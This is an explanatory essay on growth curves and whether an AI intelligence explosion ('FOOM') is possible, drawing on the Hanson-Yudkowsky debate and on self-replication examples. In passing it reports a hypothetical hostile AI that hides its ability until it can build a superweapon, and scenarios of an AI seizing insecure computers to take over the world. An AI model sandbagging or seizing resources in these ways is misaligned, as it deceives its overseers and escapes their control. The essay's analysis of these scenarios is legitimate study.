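# Sigmoid and exponential growth, and whether an intelligence explosion (FOOM) can happen in a finite universe

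## What is the argument, and what shapes can growth take?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence that would begin once machines could design better machines. The term comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), an essay that later writers usually date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. He reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence "far behind". Researchers now use the term recursive self-improvement for the underlying loop, in which each AI system helps to build the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay from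 the research organisation Forethought, uses that term broadly enough to include cases where humans still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon taper off, so recursive self-improvement can happen without an explosion. A very fast explosion is informally called FOOM, though different writers use the name in different senses.

A common objection to the idea of an intelligence explosion is that "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids". A sigmoid, or S-curve, starts out nearly exponential and then flattens at a ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog essay against the slogan, describes how the objection usually arises. Someone shows a chart of AI capability heading towards a worrying level, and a critic redraws the line so that it levels off below that point. Latent Space's *ok foomer*, a newsletter essay from the early ChatGPT boom, takes the critic's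 side. It tells readers to ask enthusiasts for explosive progress about S-curves, and recalls the people who posted Covid case counts every day while the numbers climbed but stopped when the numbers levelled off.

### A strong argument and a weak one

The slogan stands for two arguments. The strong form is meant to rule out a FOOM altogether:

1. The matter and energy within reach of any process are finite.
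2. Growth that depends on finite resources must eventually stop.
3. A FOOM needs growth without end.
4. Therefore a FOOM is impossible.

The physicist Theodore Modis defended a similar argument in his paper *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). He held that every natural process that looks exponential eventually turns out to follow an S-curve, "thus excluding runaway situations".

The second step is hard to dispute for anything made of matter. In the talk *Arithmetic, Population and Energy*, the physicist Albert Bartlett projected a world population growing at 1.3% a year. After 780 years there would be one person on every square metre of dry land, and after 2,400 years the people would weigh as much as the Earth. Even growth this modest has to end, and Bartlett expected it to end long before 780 years had passed.

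Space travel could not sustain exponential growth forever. Sandberg (2009) pointed out in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that nothing travels faster than light, so a civilisation can reach a volume of at most 4πc³t³/3 in time t, where c is the speed of light. That volume grows as the cube of time, and every exponential eventually overtakes every cubic. This limit implies only that growth must slow to a polynomial rate. Since a cubic keeps rising, concluding that growth must stop completely requires the further premise that the total within reach is finite. Sandberg was less sure that the argument applies to knowledge, because the known physical limits on storing information are very wide. He suggested that knowledge might still have a ceiling if the universe contains a limited number of useful facts and each discovery makes the next one harder.

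The argument depends mostly on its third step, which does not follow from physics. Good's definition compares machines with people and does not mention unlimited growth. Sandberg sorted the meanings of "technological singularity" into nine kinds. One was progress that becomes infinite at a finite date, which he thought few people, if any, found plausible. He also complained that the word "singularity" had led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Measurements of AI progress cannot settle whether a FOOM needs endless growth, which depends on what "FOOM" means and how the mechanism would work.

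The weak form of the argument is only that the curve will flatten soon, before AI reaches whatever level is in dispute. It doesn't depend on cosmology, because a shortage of chips, electricity or training data could flatten the curve even in an infinite universe. But it requires an estimate of where the ceiling lies relative to both today's level and the level in dispute. The strong form doesn't require that estimate, because its conclusion would be the same whether the ceiling were ten times or a trillion times the present level.

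Modis estimated from the histories of American oil production, transistors per chip and world population that a trend starts to have serious effects on society when it reaches 7% to 13% of its ceiling, after which it can grow at most about fourteenfold. This is the right kind of evidence for the weak form, but the general rule behind it is shaky. Modis assumed that a process below a tenth of its final size cannot have a serious impact, and compared it to a seedling that a rabbit can still eat. But a process with a very high ceiling might change society a great deal at a thousandth of its final size, and ruling that out would require already knowing that the ceiling was low.

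Astral Codex Ten concedes that the slogan is "technically true", since every process eventually hits physical or practical limits, but replies that growth need not start to flatten just when someone looks at the chart. Both points seem right. The mistake is to conclude that growth is ending now because it will almost certainly end eventually.

### Exponential growth and the bottle

Exponential growth has been central to arguments about population since Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population can outgrow food production. Bartlett (2004), in *Long-Term Energy Solutions*, was still defending this point against the charge that history had refuted it. Forty years after Malthus, the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst added a term for crowding and obtained the logistic curve, the standard S-curve.

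Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. If A is the size of the growing quantity and k is the rate, then

dA/dt = kA, with the solution A(t) = A₀e^(kt),

where A₀ is the starting size and e is about 2.718. The time needed to double never changes: it is (ln 2)/k, or roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate. At 5% a year a quantity doubles every 14 years, and at 7% every ten. Exponential growth can thus be slow. A savings account that pays 1% grows exponentially and takes 70 years to double.

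Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand, and each one adds more than all the growth before it. Bartlett illustrated this with the story of the chessboard, which has one grain of wheat on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The fourth square gets eight grains, while the first three hold seven in total. Filling the whole board would take about 400 times the world's 1990 wheat harvest.

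In his best-known example, from *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (1978), Bartlett imagined a strain of bacteria that doubles every minute. One bacterium goes into a bottle at 11:00, and the bottle is full at noon. It was half full at 11:59. At 11:55 it was only 3% full and would have looked almost empty. Bartlett had in mind both fossil fuels and his home town of Boulder, Colorado. Someone had written to a newspaper there that population growth was no problem because the valley had fifteen times as much open land as developed land, which is equivalent to the bottle at four minutes before noon.

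If the bacteria discover three more empty bottles at 11:59, they have four times as much space as before, and they fill it all by 12:02.

The example supports scepticism about explosions because it shows that a limit can be very near when it looks distant, and that a huge addition to the resource allows only two more doublings. If AI progress uses up electricity or data exponentially, new power stations and datasets may delay the limit by less than their size suggests.

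But the same bottle also counts against the strong form of the argument. Although the bottle was finite from the start, the population inside it grew from one to 2⁶⁰, about a billion billion, in one hour. Half of the final population appeared in the last minute, so growth was fastest just before the bottle filled. The extra bottles allowed only two more minutes of growth, but in that time the population quadrupled.

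Toback's *The AI Bottle* contains both readings. He applies Bartlett's example to AI and lists finite inputs that AI depends on, including public text written by humans, which researchers have estimated could run out between 2026 and 2032. He also warns that the shift from useful tool to complete economic and cognitive displacement would happen in the last "minute". However, he is only supposing that the present is like 11:55, whereas Bartlett knew when noon was because he had chosen the size of the bottle.

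### Logistic growth

Bartlett's bacteria grow at full speed until they hit the glass. Verhulst's equation describes a gentler end, in which growth slows as the ceiling approaches:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), with the solution A(t) = K / (1 + ((K − A₀)/A₀)e^(−kt)).

K is the ceiling, which ecologists call the carrying capacity. Modis explained that under this equation, the speed of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come. Growth is therefore slow at the beginning, when there is little to build on, and at the end, when little room remains.

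The percentage growth rate is k(1 − A/K), so it falls from the start, though at first too little to notice. But the amount added per year keeps increasing until the inflection point, where A reaches half the ceiling, and declines after that.

A logistic curve initially resembles an exponential, but the exponential is higher by a factor of 1/(1 − A/K). Modis tabulated this gap for curves between a tenth and a half of the way up. The table below gives some of those values, plus one at each end calculated from the formula.

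| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth rate, as a share of k | How far the exponential lies above the S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 11% |
| 25% | 75% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 900% |

At 1% of the ceiling, an observer would have to tell a growth rate of k from one of 0.99k. Real data are rarely clean enough for that, and *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* also notes that the term that causes the flattening may be invisible in early data.

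Suppose a quantity starts at 1, doubles every year at first, and has a ceiling of 1,000,000. A million is just under 2²⁰, so there is room for about 20 doublings. After 16 years, an unlimited exponential would reach 65,536. The logistic curve reaches about 61,500, which is 6% of the ceiling, and is still growing at 94% of its original rate. On most charts the two lines would be hard to tell apart. The logistic curve then bends quickly, passing a tenth of its ceiling shortly before year 17, half in year 20, and nine-tenths shortly after year 23.

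A critic who said in year 10 that this curve was a sigmoid would be right, but the quantity would still grow almost a thousandfold. If the ceiling were a billion instead of a million, the bend would come only ten years later, as with the extra bottles. The ceiling of a million is arbitrary, and K can't be derived from the equation, for AI or for anything else. Finiteness alone also doesn't guarantee a smooth, symmetrical S, because a population can overshoot its resources and crash.

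### Hyperbolic growth

The debate about intelligence explosions involves super-exponential growth as well as the slogan's two curves, sigmoid and exponential. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate. In super-exponential growth the percentage rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gave the economic intuition that a larger economy has more capacity to innovate and so may double even faster.

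Economists usually write this with an exponent r, the returns parameter:

dA/dt = kA^r.

With r = 1 this is ordinary exponential growth. Between 0 and 1 growth is slower than exponential, and r = 0 gives a straight line. Above 1 the growth is hyperbolic. The case r = 2 has an especially simple solution:

A(t) = A₀ / (1 − kA₀t).

The denominator of that fraction reaches zero at t = 1/(kA₀), where the equation gives an infinite value. Growth that becomes infinite at a finite time is called singular. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that growth can be super-exponential without being singular. Its example is the equation dA/dt = A log A, which produces an exponential of an exponential. This outgrows every ordinary exponential but stays finite at all times.

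Suppose a hyperbolic quantity with r = 2 starts at 1 and takes one year to double for the first time. The second doubling takes six months, the third takes three months, and the infinite series of doublings takes two years in total. The twentieth doubling finishes about a minute before the two years are up. An exponential quantity that also doubles in the first year takes 20 years to double 20 times.

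Hyperbolic growth can even come out of a logistic equation, if the ceiling moves. Sandberg described a population model in which the ceiling is proportional to the level of technology T, while technology grows in proportion to both itself and the population N:

dN/dt = a(bT − N)N and dT/dt = cNT,

where a, b and c are constants. At any fixed level of technology the population would follow an S-curve. With technology free to rise, more people produce more technology, which raises the ceiling and makes room for more people, and the result is a hyperbola with a date of infinity. A crowding term in an equation does not therefore guarantee an S-curve. The ceiling must also stay where it is, or at least rise more slowly than the quantity underneath it.

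No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbola must stop fitting the data before the date at which it reaches infinity. Multiplying the right-hand side of the equation by (1 − A/K), as Verhulst did, adds a fixed ceiling K. With the same million-fold ceiling as before, the quantity no longer becomes infinite, and it passes half its ceiling about twelve minutes after the two years end.

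## What do people mean by FOOM?

Whether a FOOM needs endless growth depends first on what the word means, and its users have never settled on one meaning. FOOM imitates a sound and is not an acronym, despite the capitals. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, suggests that the sound may be that of a substance instantly expanding to a huge volume.

### The debate of 2008

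The word "foom" comes from an argument in late 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who were then writing for the same blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of their in-person debate in 2011. The foreword uses "foom" to mean "very quickly" and describes the main dispute as whether an AI with general intelligence could make itself more capable that quickly.

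In November 2008 Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's view in a post called "AI Go Foom" so that he could answer it. In his summary, a machine could rewrite all its own code and redesign its own hardware, whereas people mostly change themselves by thinking new thoughts. A machine improving itself would therefore improve faster than a human brain, and faster still as it got smarter. With a large enough advantage, a single computer could go in a few days from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that self-improvement should come out either "flat" or "FOOM", depending on whether the AI was above a certain threshold. He later said that Hanson had described only one of the possible paths, though a major one.

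Yudkowsky gave his own definition on 1 December, in a post on recursive self-improvement. He expected AI to undergo "a fast, local increase in capability" at some point, with "fast" meaning weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He used "FOOM" to mean "way the hell smarter than anything else around" and able to quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. His example was molecular nanotechnology, building machines molecule by molecule, which the AI might begin by ordering custom proteins over the internet with 72-hour delivery.

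Taken literally, this definition makes FOOM a level of capability, so an AI that took three centuries to reach that level would also count. The word "fast" adds the speed, and "local" adds most of the idea that one system pulls ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky can hardly have meant to include such a slow rise, because the next day he used "AI go FOOM" as another name for a hard takeoff, a sudden and very fast rise to superhuman ability. Later that month, Yudkowsky (2008) applied the word to the increase itself in *What I Think, If Not Why*. He expected an AI's improvements to carry it "to near the limits of their current hardware", so FOOM in this sense has an upper limit.

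His idea of "fast" had also become looser. Earlier in the month he had contrasted "fast" with "years", but he now wrote that a FOOM that took two years would still support his argument. He was measuring time in computer steps. A processor core running at 2 gigahertz can carry out about 10¹⁵ steps in sequence in a week, 10¹⁷ in two years and 10¹⁹ in a century, and he considered that whole range narrow. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. The response was that the foom would still be local, and that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of.

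### Hanson's local explosion

Yudkowsky noted that most people who rejected his scenario objected to the word "fast", while Hanson objected to "local". Hanson had estimated future growth from earlier speed-ups such as farming and industry, and he did not predict that growth would soon run out. Yudkowsky understood him to expect an economy that doubled every month, which would grow about four-thousandfold in a year. At a more familiar pace of one doubling every 15 years, that much growth would take 180 years.

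Hanson later called the scenario he doubted a "local explosion". In it, one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources builds a machine that a single person with ordinary tools can usually outperform, and within weeks that machine is powerful enough to take over the world. His objection was therefore also about speed, in that he found it implausible that one project could move so much faster than everyone else.

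Hanson had opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team built computer tools in order to build better ones. Engelbart understood very early what such tools would look like, and in 1968 his team demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community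 of builders and users.

In 2010 Hanson made the same point about cities. New York is enormously valuable because of how it is organised, but nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to suddenly make one city far better than the others, because cities work well by getting many details right. He thought minds were similar. He also argued that the feedback effects that would help a small project, such as better software for writing software, would help its competitors nearly as much. A project could cut itself off to protect its discoveries, but then it would have less to sell and less money to grow.

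Hanson's argument does not depend on resources being finite. A small project has few resources compared with the rest of the world, and the same would be true in an infinite universe. Anyone who cites the 2008 debate in support of the S-curve objection is therefore citing a different argument. Hanson's reasoning allows the whole world's growth to speed up enormously, as long as no single project gets far ahead of the others.

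Yudkowsky thought Engelbart was the wrong comparison, because Engelbart's tools could not redesign Engelbart's brain. An AI that improved its own way of thinking would immediately use the improvement to look for the next one. Nobody can rewrite human brains, so the process could not spread through them and the gains would stay within the AI. He added that an AI could suddenly acquire a lot of hardware by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet.

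Yudkowsky's precedent for a takeover was the human brain, which gave one species control of the planet. This shows that one group can keep an advantage in intelligence while all the others fall behind. It is weaker evidence that one project could do the same in weeks, because the growth of the human brain took around five million years by his own account, and the winner was a species made up of many competing individuals. Hanson's examples come from industries in which people can copy their rivals' ideas, so they show little about what would happen if the important improvements were hidden inside one machine.

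Hanson and Yudkowsky were already using the word more broadly during the debate. Hanson called one of his posts "Emulations Go Foom", after the brain emulations (software copies of human brains) that he expected to arrive before other kinds of advanced AI. Yudkowsky, trying to summarise Hanson's view, described a "collective FOOM" in which many specialised AIs trade knowledge and skills, and the benefits spread through the world economy. There would be no single winner, and growth would still be exponential, as it is now, but with a much shorter doubling time. Yudkowsky warned that he might be misrepresenting Hanson, but he was willing to call this kind of growth FOOM.

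### How the meanings multiplied

Later writers often use the word for a process. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a sceptical essay, describes a rapid "foom" loop in which an AI slightly better than people at designing AI builds a better one, which then builds its own successor. One forum writer defined FOOM as an open-ended process that optimises itself. He added "open-ended" to exclude programs such as compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions. A compiler can make itself faster by processing its own code, but repeating this brings no further gain. Unlike the essay's loop, the process he defined does not have to be fast.

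Other people treat FOOM as a synonym for Good's "intelligence explosion", and some justify this by comparing a self-improving AI to a nuclear pile going critical. Yudkowsky made a similar comparison in 2008. Neutrons follow the same rules in a small pile of uranium as in a large one, but adding uranium can push the pile past the point where the reaction sustains itself. The comparison illustrates crossing a threshold and doesn't imply endless growth, since a pile contains a finite amount of uranium.

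FOOM probably most often means a hard takeoff, and AISafety.info calls the two terms more or less synonymous. A reference entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, defines a hard takeoff, or an AI "going FOOM", as an abrupt and local expansion within minutes, days or months. The entry also says that people casually call any AI takeoff "AI FOOM". It defines a takeoff as the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which can be soft and last for decades, so the casual meaning includes slow takeoffs that the narrower one excludes.

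A hard takeoff and an intelligence explosion can also each happen without the other. As AISafety.info explains, a hard takeoff does not require self-improvement, and Yudkowsky now thinks that human researchers may produce a large enough leap before self-improvement gets going. The AI researcher Paul Christiano considers an intelligence explosion very likely but expects a slow takeoff. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten essay, gives Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which is that the world economy doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. His forecast therefore includes a FOOM only if the word means an intelligence explosion rather than a hard takeoff.

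The same essay shows why it matters whether FOOM implies a discontinuity (an actual jump). In its example, a hostile AI's IQ doubles every six months. The AI is at 200 and needs to reach 800 to build a superweapon, so it pretends to be weaker for a year. Outsiders would see almost nothing happen and then a sudden FOOM, even though the AI's ability had followed a smooth exponential the whole time.

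### Complaints about vagueness

Readers of the 2008 posts soon complained that the word FOOM was too vague. One persistent critic thought it odd to use it for a level of capability, because slow progress can also lead to a high level. He wrote that molecular nanotechnology might be a homework exercise in the 29th century without any sudden burst of progress before then. Anyone who claimed that a FOOM would be fast needed to say when it started, when it ended, and what had to happen in between.

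Some of the replies tried to supply these details. One commenter measured time from when an AI about as intelligent as a bright human came online. Another first described FOOM as quick self-improvement that gave an AI "indefinitely large" influence over the world. When the critic asked how large that was, the commenter replaced the phrase with a list of conditions: the AI could easily wipe out humanity, humans could do little to stop it from achieving almost any goal, and it would gain nothing by bargaining with them. The critic objected that an AI might meet these conditions only because humans were already weak at the starting point. He suggested speaking of degrees of FOOM and leaving it to anyone who wanted a yes-or-no answer to say what they were measuring.

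Another commenter thought the trouble was that one word covered both a cause (self-improvement) and a speed. He estimated that 90% of what he wanted to say would apply either to any very sudden leap, whatever its cause, or to any self-improving AI, fast or not. He thought it would be better to have to name the cause and the speed separately when he meant both.

The complaint about vagueness seems justified. It also applies to people who say a FOOM is impossible, since they need to say which kind of FOOM they mean.

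### Does anyone mean growth without limit?

None of these writers uses FOOM to mean literally unbounded growth. The closest is Hanson's summary of Yudkowsky, in which a mind without arbitrary capacity limits can probably go on improving itself "indefinitely". But the story in that summary ends when the computer is smart enough to take over the world, and it doesn't require the improvement to continue after that. The commenter who wrote "indefinitely large" dropped the phrase as soon as someone questioned it.

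In his post on hard takeoff, Yudkowsky said he was not predicting growth that becomes infinite in a finite time, and gave the equation dy/dt = e^y as an example of such growth. He expected physics to limit both what finite hardware can do and how much hardware anyone can assemble in a finite time. He argued that these limits would not affect his prediction if they were very high compared with human brains. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he similarly summarised Good's thesis as a process that could continue until it vastly exceeded human intelligence.

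Sceptics have also used the word for finite events. One LessWrong essay is subtitled *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*, and a foom that has already happened must have been finite. The essay's author once added half a megabyte of memory to an old computer and, years later, 2,048 megabytes to a new one. The second upgrade was about four thousand times larger but felt much the same, because each had doubled the machine's memory. He took this to illustrate a general rule that each doubling of resources brings roughly the same gain in capability.

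Recent writing still mostly uses the word in its narrow, dramatic sense. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) describes a small team whose system goes from "unimpressive" to superintelligence in days, weeks or perhaps months, by recursive self-improvement and with very little computing power. He is more sympathetic to this scenario than most of his colleagues. He thinks the great majority of AI safety researchers see it as somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified". This is his impression, not a survey result, and it concerns only that scenario. A researcher could reject it and still expect a very fast intelligence explosion that involved large companies and enormous data centres. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) bases its analysis on Good's term and on "recursive self-improvement", neither of which suggests a small team in a basement.

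A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* endorsed the idea of a milder "relatively-slow-foom". He expected better software to improve AI by a factor of between ten and a thousand, until further progress had to wait for slow and expensive changes in hardware. He thought the most likely result was roughly a hundredfold improvement over six to twelve months, and he was worried about this kind of foom even though it had an explicit limit.

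The strong argument's third step, that a FOOM needs growth without end, is therefore not true by definition in any established sense of the word. It could still be true if self-improvement had to be endless to be explosive, but that would need a separate argument. The table compares what each sense requires.

| Sense of FOOM | Growth without limit? | A particular speed? | A discontinuity? | A single winner? |
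|---|---|---|---|---|
| A level of capability far above everything else | No | No, although the AI must then produce new technology quickly | No | Yes, at least for a time |
| Open-ended self-improvement | No, but it must not stop after a round or two | Not by definition, though some writers describe it as rapid | No | No |
| An intelligence explosion | No | Rapid, with no agreed figure | No | No |
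| A hard takeoff | No | Yes, usually minutes to months | Usually | Often, but not in every definition |
| Hanson's local explosion | No | Yes, about weeks | No, very fast growth is enough | Yes |
| Any AI takeoff | No | No | No | No |

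## What stops self-replication, and how far does it get first?

If a FOOM need not be endless, it isn't ruled out just because every growth process stops. How much a process changes its surroundings before it stops matters more. Self-replicators are a useful test because each new copy helps make more copies, much as Good expected each machine to help design the next. Each case below stops at a local limit, far short of the limits of a finite universe, but several transform their surroundings first.

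### Bacteria

A bacterium grows and splits in two. *The Growth of Bacterial Cultures* (Monod, 1949) divides the growth of a culture into six phases. There is no growth during the lag phase. Growth then accelerates, becomes exponential, slows down, stops in the stationary phase and turns negative as cells die. Any of these phases can be missing, and Monod noted that the slowdown is often too short to notice. A real culture can therefore be closer to the abrupt end in Bartlett's bottle than to the smooth logistic curve.

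The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* can double every 20 minutes under ideal conditions. One cell weighs about a trillionth of a gram, so it would take about 6 × 10³⁹ cells, or roughly 2¹³², to match the mass of the Earth. A single cell would reach that number after 132 doublings, which take 44 hours. The biologist Eric Pianka, in *Exponential Population Growth*, calculated that the bacteria would cover the planet a foot deep after 36 hours. By the end of the second day they would outweigh the Earth 2,664 times, according to the biochemist Nick Lane, quoted in *It is hard for complex organisms to evolve*.

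Growth in a flask stops far short of this. A dense culture holds about a billion cells per millilitre, so a one-litre flask is full at about a trillion cells. A single cell reaches that number in 40 doublings, or a little over 13 hours. The whole population then weighs about a gram and would need another 92 doublings to match the mass of the Earth.

Monod listed three common reasons why growth stops: the cells use up a nutrient, poison themselves with their own waste, or make their surroundings too acidic or alkaline. When a single nutrient limits growth, total growth is proportional to the amount supplied. In one set of measurements that he reproduced, purple bacteria given half a milligram of acetate per millilitre produced 0.18 milligrams of new cells. With one milligram they produced 0.36, and with three milligrams 1.12. Total growth in these experiments depends on the amount of food,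 not on how fast the bacteria divide, and a biologist who knows the yield per milligram can calculate it before the experiment starts.

Lane also points out that wild bacteria are usually half starved and spend most of their lives waiting for food. They can double every 20 minutes, but they usually don't, so sceptics of explosive growth can fairly cite them as an example.

### Epidemics

A virus makes copies of itself inside people, and it needs people who are not yet immune. William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published the standard model of this process in 1927. It divides the population into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered (R), who are immune. With each group written as a share of the population, the equations are

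dS/dt = −βSI, dI/dt = βSI − γI, dR/dt = γI.

Here β measures how quickly infected people pass on the disease, and γ how quickly they recover. New infections depend on meetings between infected and susceptible people, so the equations multiply S by I. The ratio β/γ is called R₀, the number of people one infected person infects when nearly everybody is still susceptible. If R₀ is 2 and people stay infectious for a week on average, at first the number of infected people doubles about every five days.

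As the virus uses up susceptible people, each case leads to fewer new ones. The number infected at any one time rises only while R₀S is above 1, so with R₀ = 2 it peaks when half the population has caught the disease. About 15% of the population is infected at that moment, and those people go on to infect others. The share z that has caught the disease by the end satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−R₀z),

which gives about 80% for R₀ = 2. The final share is 58% if R₀ is 1.5 and 94% if it is 3. Someone who announced at the peak that the curve had turned would be right, but more than a third of all the infections would still be to come.

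The model assumes that people mix at random and do not change their behaviour. But people did change their behaviour during the first Covid waves of 2020, and in many countries infections fell after only a small minority had caught the virus. Most people were still susceptible, so further waves followed when people resumed contact. A temporary change in conditions can therefore flatten a growth curve long before a shortage of the resource would.

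### Nuclear fission

When a nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it can split, releasing energy and usually two or three new neutrons. These can split more nuclei, so the neutrons multiply by consuming uranium, though some escape or are absorbed by nuclei that do not split. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission. If it is below 1, the chain reaction dies out; at exactly 1, it runs at constant power; and above 1, it grows exponentially.

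In a bomb, the generation time, from one fission to the next, is about ten nanoseconds (billionths of a second). A kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ nuclei, or roughly 2⁸¹. If we take the multiplication factor to be 2 for simplicity, a chain starting from one neutron splits them all in about 80 generations, or less than a millionth of a second. About 99.9% of the energy is released in the last ten generations.

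That energy also stops the chain. It heats the core, which expands, and more neutrons then escape without hitting a nucleus. The multiplication factor falls below 1 and the reaction dies out while most of the fuel remains. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium and fissioned less than one kilogram, or a little over 1%. The Nagasaki bomb compressed its core and fissioned roughly one of its six kilograms of plutonium.

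Fission in a bomb stops well before the fuel runs out, but it is still an explosion. The Hiroshima bomb released as much energy as about 15,000 tons of TNT.

But a chain reaction can sustain itself without exploding. A reactor runs with its multiplication factor at 1. Fewer than 1% of the neutrons emerge late, up to about a minute after the fission that led to them. Operators keep the chain reaction dependent on these late neutrons, so the power changes slowly enough for them to adjust it with control rods.

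### Overshoot and collapse

A population that reaches a limit may shrink instead of staying level. A bacterial culture plateaus only temporarily, because depleted food and accumulated waste eventually kill cells faster than they divide (The Scientist, *Bacterial Growth Curve Phases and Assessment Methods*). Populations of larger animals can decline without plateauing first.

In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea, as an emergency food supply for the men at a radio station. The men soon left, and the island had no wolves. The biologist David Klein counted 1,350 reindeer in 1957 and 6,000 in 1963. The animals ate most of the slow-growing lichen they depended on in winter, and nearly all of them starved in the severe winter of 1963–64. Klein found 42 in 1966, all but one female, and the herd later died out.

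There was little warning in the counts. The herd grew by about 34% a year until 1957 and about 28% a year from then until 1963, which looks like the start of a gentle slowdown. A logistic curve drawn through the three counts has a ceiling above 18,000, about three times Klein's highest count. The curve was wrong because it assumes a fixed ceiling, but the reindeer were lowering theirs by destroying their food.

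This case supports the claim that growth must end, but it weakens the reassurance that people often take from the word "sigmoid".

### Machines that build themselves

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to work seriously on how a machine could reproduce. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer workshop, describes his ideas. In his first model, a machine moves about in a "sea" of spare parts and follows instructions on a tape. It picks up parts, throws back the wrong ones and joins the right ones until it has built a duplicate with a blank memory. It then copies the tape into the duplicate and switches it on. Because the machine only has to copy the tape, the tape needs no description of itself. This answers a common objection that a self-reproducing machine would have to contain a complete description of itself,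 including a description of the description, and so on forever. Von Neumann later gave a rigorous version on an imaginary checkerboard, in which each square can be in any of 29 states.

The sea of parts leaves out the hardest practical problem, which is that a real replicator must make all its own parts from raw materials. Engineers call this closure. The NASA team proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon. Using only local resources and established processing methods, it would grow into a complete factory and then build copies of itself. The designers aimed for a replication time of one year. If every factory achieved this, there would be about a thousand after ten years and a million after twenty, and after 59 years they would weigh as much as the Moon.

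Other limits would come much sooner. If the factory could make 99% of its own mass but had to import the rest, a million copies would need a million tons of shipments from Earth. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, add that a replicator will probably wear out after a certain number of copies, or that its owners may give it other work. Some designs are meant to switch to other work. *Are self replicating machines feasible* describes a hypothetical one-tonne seed that would cost $2 billion to deliver to the Moon. It would produce a million machines in under 13 generations, which would lower the delivery cost from $2 million per kilogram to $2. The owners would then have enough machines, so the machines would stop replicating and start making useful products.

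Nobody has built such a factory. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (2024) proposes starting with a seed of only 10 tonnes.

### Runaway nanoreplicators

A more frightening scenario, often called "gray goo", involves hypothetical microscopic robots that eat living things and turn them into more robots. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Robert Freitas (2000) thought that such robots were very unlikely to arise by accident, but he calculated how fast they could consume the biosphere if somebody built them.

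Freitas estimated that a minimal robot of about 70 million atoms could replicate in roughly 100 seconds. If each new part starts work as soon as it is finished, the total mass doubles about every 70 seconds. At that rate, unrestricted growth from a single robot would turn all the carbon in living things into robots in a little over two hours.

Freitas then considered what would slow the robots down. Robots drifting on the wind from one place would need about 30 days to spread around the world, but releasing them at a million places would cut this to 40 minutes. A shortage of sulphur could make each replication take up to 41 times as long. The most important limit was heat, because he assumed that building each kilogram of robots would give off about 100 megajoules, so replicating too fast would cook the biomass they were eating.

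In one of his examples, the robots keep the Earth's average temperature at or below 300 kelvin (27°C). They grow exponentially until they weigh about 50 million tonnes, or 0.001% of all living matter. By his formula, this takes less than two hours. After that they can add only a fixed mass per second, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and the remaining 17 or so doublings take about seven months. At a slower pace, which would warm the planet by about 4°C, the whole process would take around 20 months.

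Exponential growth stops when the robots have consumed a hundred-thousandth of the biosphere, but they go on to consume the rest. The heat limit still matters a great deal, because seven months is long enough to detect the robots and respond, and two hours probably is not. Freitas himself drew this conclusion and recommended constant monitoring for such activity. Peter McCluskey objected that the robots could quickly cut up most living things and postpone the steps that give off the most heat, which would be just as bad for people. The heat limit is therefore a firmer limit on how fast the robots can convert the biosphere than on how fast they can destroy it.

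### Robot factories

Recent estimates apply the same reasoning to the ordinary economy. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, assumes that AI can do all human work at a competitive cost, including controlling robots, and that no other technology improves. Factories could then produce their own workers. Binder combined American data on what 402 industries buy from one another with von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can reproduce itself. He found that physical output could double in about a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. If people consumed half of the output, doubling would take about 20 months.

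Such growth would start slowly because the world has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. His more detailed analysis, *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, finds that building four times today's stock of factories and machines would use up most of the remaining oil. Replacing fossil fuels would lengthen the doubling time to about two years at present costs. Metals would become more expensive to mine, but this would barely slow growth.

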